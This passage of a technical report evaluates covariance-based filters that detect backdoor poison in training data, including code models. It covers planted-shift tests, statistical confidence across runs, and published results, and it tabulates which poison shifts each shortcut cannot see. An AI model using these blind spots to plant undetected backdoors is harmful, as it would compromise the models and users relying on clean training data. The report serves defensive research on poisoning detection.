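The next table shows why the test needs both kinds of direction. It gives the expected result of planting 25 examples in the running example at Δ = 10, assuming that the filter removes 37 examples, the data are Gaussian and the covariance estimates are accurate.

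| Clean variance along the shift | Top projection, no whitening | Top 50 directions, then whitening | Whitening with the nine other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 removed | 25 removed | 25 removed |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2 | 25 |

With shifts along high-variance directions only, all three filters would look perfect.

Theory suggests which values of Δ to try. In 50 dimensions with a known Σ, the shift becomes visible in the top direction at about 5.7 clean standard deviations for 5 planted examples, 2.6 for 25 and 1.9 for 50. A curve that rises much later points to discarded directions or a poor covariance estimate. (With an assumed ε of 0.05 the filter removes 37 examples, so it can never catch more than 74% of 50.)

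Step 4 chooses k again because the best setting changes with the amount of poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) scored training examples for code models by their projections on several top directions, without whitening. With 1% poison, the average success rate of the backdoor after filtering and retraining was 10.8% when the score used ten or more directions and 97.8% when it used fewer. With 5% poison, using fewer directions was slightly better, with a success rate of 75.9% compared with 82.2% for ten or more. The setting commonly used in earlier studies was not the best in six of the nine attack scenarios.

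#### False removals and left-out scores

SPECTRE removes a fixed number of examples from each class it filters, so it would remove 37 of the 500 images in a clean CIFAR-100 class, or 3,700 images if it filtered all 100 classes. For such a filter, step 7 should measure how often a clean class gets a higher mean QUE score than a planted one. For a filter with a cutoff, it should measure how often any example in a clean class exceeds the cutoff. If none does in 100 independent clean classes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still extends up to 3.6%.

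A cutoff also requires comparable scores, and examples used to estimate the covariance look closer to the mean. To avoid this, a defender can split the class into ten parts and score each part with a mean, projection and covariance estimated from the other nine. Each estimate then uses 450 examples, compared with 250 if the class is split in half. Leaving out one example at a time doesn't change a ranking by ordinary Mahalanobis distance, because the left-out distance always increases with the ordinary one. Splitting the class into ten parts doesn't prevent masking, since each estimate still contains 22 or 23 of the 25 poisoned examples.

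#### Real triggers

Moving stored representations tests only the statistical part of the filter. How far a real attack shifts them depends on the network, so a defender should also put actual triggers into a few classes, retrain and filter. This should be done with more than one attack, because a detector's success can vary widely between attacks. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that one detector in its comparison found 99.9% of the poison in one attack on Tiny ImageNet and 15.5% in another.

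The share of poison removed is also an imperfect guide to whether the backdoor survives. Across all their settings, Le and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.31 between this share and the defence's success after retraining, compared with 0.76 for the share of remaining examples that are clean. Even the second measure can mislead. With a newer code model, two settings both left data that were 99.9568% clean, yet the backdoor worked 100% of the time after one and 50% after the other.

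### How much a single run shows

Suppose the filter removes all 25 planted examples. If the examples are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the removal rate runs from about 86% to 100%, because a filter with a true rate of 86% would still catch all 25 about 2.5% of the time. (A one-sided 95% bound would be 89%.)

But the planted examples are correlated, because they share one shift and the filter scores them all with the same estimated covariance and directions. If the shift is close to the visibility threshold, the filter may catch nearly all of them in one run and hardly any in the next. In the extreme case, where the filter catches either all or none of them, a run counts as a single observation, and one success shows only that the filter succeeds more than 2.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between examples in the same run, 25 examples carry as much information as 25/(1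 + 24 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9 independent ones.

The defender therefore has to repeat the test and count runs. If every run succeeds, the lower limit on the success rate is 29% after 3 runs, 83% after 20 and 95% after 72. Three runs are common in this field. For example, *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) reports the accuracy and attack success of defended models over three independent experiments.

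The runs should use different planted examples, directions and classes, and different training seeds when the triggers are real. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, trained five networks on clean CIFAR-10 data, changing only the random seed, and applied activation clustering to each. The clustering flagged 1,731 of the 50,000 images for one seed, 1,499 for another and none for the other three. Treating the images in the first run as independent would give a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, plus or minus 0.2 percentage points, but the rates in the other four runs all fall outside that range.

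Small numbers of trials can also make a filter look better than it is. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that compares images with a few verified clean and poisoned ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the filter removed about half of 250 poisoned images and cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. With 20 trials, that is a drop from six successes to two. Even if the filter had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

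### Published tests on small classes

SPECTRE's original tests used 5,000 clean images per class. *SCR* (2026) includes results for SPECTRE on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 500 images per class. Its poison rates seem to be percentages of the whole training set, since 0.1% of CIFAR-100 is 50 images, or 10% of one class, and the paper also gives 10% of the target class as the rate for that attack. The counts below are based on that reading.

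| Data set and attack | Poisoned images in the target class | Poison removed | Expected from random removal in that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BAAT | 500 of 5,000 | 97.0% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, BAAT | 50 of 500 | 100% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, SSBA | 2,500 of 3,000 | 82.9% | 83% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 1,000 of 1,500 | 50.8% | 67% |
| Tiny ImageNet, FTrojan | 5,000 of 5,500 | 90.7% | 91% |

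The last column assumes that the filter removes as many images as there are poisoned ones, all from the target class. The false positive rates support this for the last three rows, where the total number of images removed almost exactly equals the number of poisoned ones. If so, removing 83% or 91% of the poison was no better than chance, and the BadNets result was worse than chance. The 0.50% false positive rate in the BadNets test amounts to about 495 clean images, nearly as many as the target class contains.

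We can learn little about small classes from these three results, because most of the target class is poisoned. A robust estimator assumes a clean majority, and here it would treat the clean images as the outliers. In the BAAT test on CIFAR-100, which is much closer to the running example, SPECTRE removed all 50 poisoned images and no clean ones, so a class of 500 can be large enough. We don't know how far the attack shifted the representations or in which directions, so we can't apply the result to a low-variance shift like the running example's.

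Two other studies used SPECTRE on Tiny ImageNet. *PSBD* (2024) compares it with several detectors but leaves out SCAn, whose eigenvalue computations took too long. *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023) uses SPECTRE to flag 5% of the images as the first step of a defence that also relabels data, so its results depend on more than the filter.

Distillation makes classes even smaller by compressing a training set into a few synthetic images per class. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used 1, 10 or 50 images per class. Poisoning one of 100 distilled images in the ordinary way gave an attack success rate of 15%. A stronger attack, which adjusts the trigger during distillation, reached almost 100% in most settings with 10 images per class. The paper reports that nine defences did not effectively stop its attacks. Distillation blends the trigger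 into the synthetic images, so there may be no separate poisoned group for a covariance filter to find.

No published experiment on these filters seems to vary class size while holding the attack, network and poison share fixed. The two BAAT rows come closest, with the same attack and poison share at 5,000 and 500 images, but they also use different data sets. Liu and colleagues vary the number of images per class, but they measure the strength of the attack, not detection.

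Such an experiment would take little compute. One could train a network on poisoned CIFAR-10, store its representations of the target class, and run the filter on random subsets of 5,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 examples, each with 5% poison. The network and attack would stay the same, so a consistent drop in the removal rate would come from having fewer examples.

### Recent failures of spectral filters

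*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested the unwhitened spectral filter on a fine-tuning set of about 1,200 examples. The attack replaced secure code with vulnerable code in 60 to 240 of them and used no trigger. With 60 poisoned examples, the filter found 28% of them using CodeT5+'s representations and 8–10% using the other two models'. It also flagged 10% of the data when nothing was poisoned.

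Judging from the precision and recall for CodeT5+, the filter flagged about 120 examples at nearly every poison level. Random flagging would therefore have found about 10% of the poison, and with 240 poisoned examples, even a perfect ranking would have found only half. Improta attributes the failure to the missing trigger. The study didn't test a version with a trigger or a larger training set, so it can't show how much the sample size contributed to the failure.

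Tamang tested the same kind of filter on small chest X-rays, with 1,214 clean images in the target class, and on CIFAR-10. Each result is the probability that a poisoned image ranks above a clean one.

| Share of the data set poisoned | X-rays | X-rays, best possible | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.934 | 0.959 |
| 5% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 0.811 | 0.851 |
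| 10% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.545 | 0.778 |

The "best possible" columns were calculated for this report. Their values are below 1 because Tamang converted each score to a percentile within its own class before comparing images across classes. If poisoned images fill the top 28% of their class, their percentiles range from 72 to 100, so many of them rank below the top clean images of the other class. The apparent decline on the X-rays comes almost entirely from this conversion, and the filter worked nearly perfectly within the class of 1,214 images.

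The measure doesn't account for the drop to 0.545 on CIFAR-10, and Tamang doesn't explain it. At that poison rate, half the target class is poisoned, so the class mean lies halfway between the clean and poisoned groups. The drop probably occurs because both groups are then equally far from the mean, and a squared projection can't separate them. This would apply to a class of any size.

SPECTRE has also failed in large classes. Han and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against four attacks that leave all labels correct and poison 500 images, or 10% of the target class. SPECTRE cut the success rate of one attack, Narcissus, from 91% to 12%. The other three use different triggers, but all select the target-class images that are most useful to poison. SPECTRE reduced the success rates of two of these from 94% to 56% and 76%, and left the third at 90%. The target class was as large as in SPECTRE's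 original tests, so small class size can't explain these failures. But we can't tell from the attack success rates whether the projection, the covariance estimate or the score was at fault.

### What each shortcut still guarantees

The next table lists what remains of the theory for each shortcut.

| Shortcut | What it assumes | Which theorem still applies, and to what | Poison it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
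| Projection on the top k directions | The shift's direction is among the k with the most variance | The robust estimation theorem, for the clean covariance in those k dimensions, if k and the directions come from other data | Shifts in discarded directions |
| Random projection | Enough of the shift survives the mixing of directions | The same theorem, without splitting the class | Most shifts along low-variance directions, if variances fall off steeply |
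| Linear shrinkage | The clean variance along the shift is not far below the ridge | Ledoit and Wolf's result on total squared error, for clean data as n and d grow | Shifts in directions with clean variance far below the ridge, unless they are very large |
| Pooling | Classes share a covariance, and most are clean along the shift | Wang and Yao's threshold for the top variance, if the reference is clean, independent and has more than d examples | Shifts common to several classes, or in directions where this class varies much less than the others |
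| Clean reference data | The data are really clean and vary like the training examples | The same threshold, under the same conditions | Shifts below the threshold |

The second case that pooling can miss is the reverse of the bird example. If the nine other classes had variance 0.1 along the shift instead of 0.01, the variance along the poison's direction after whitening would be 0.0575/0.1 ≈ 0.58, less than along an ordinary direction.

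The assumption that reference data are clean is also fragile. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which five defences failed when less than 1% of their supposedly clean set was poisoned, and in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images with altered features but correct labels. In the running example, if 1% of the 4,500 reference examples had the same shift as the poison, the variance along that shift after whitening would fall from 5.75 to 2.9, just below the threshold of 3.0.

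A theorem applied in k dimensions gives no guarantee about the discarded dimensions. At k = 50, it covers 1,275 of the 500,500 free entries in the running example's covariance matrix. Even if all 1,275 were estimated exactly, the filter would miss the poison, because the poison's direction is not among the 50 retained.

**The theorem does not cover choosing k from the same data.** Hayase and colleagues use the class itself to choose both the directions and their number, k, so the projected examples are no longer the independent draws that the theorem assumes. The theorem also guarantees success with a probability of only 9/10 for a single k, so adding the failure probabilities over 100 values of k gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing. Choosing k and the directions from other classes would avoid the problem without splitting the class, but the poison's variance would no longer help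 to keep its direction among those chosen.

**Bounds without usable constants do not give a guarantee for a class of 500 examples.** The theorem behind SPECTRE requires on the order of k²/ε² examples. Even with a constant of 1 and no logarithmic factors, 500 examples at ε = 0.05 would be enough for only one dimension, and 5,000 for only three. The theorem therefore doesn't explain SPECTRE's experimental successes with dozens of dimensions. For 500 examples, the better rate of ε²k² + k would allow 290 dimensions if the constant were 1, 45 if it were 10 and 5 if it were 100.

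A planted-shift test gives usable estimates of detection power for a class of 500, but only for shifts like those planted. An attacker who knows the filter can choose other shifts, so the planted ones should include the kinds in the last column of the table.
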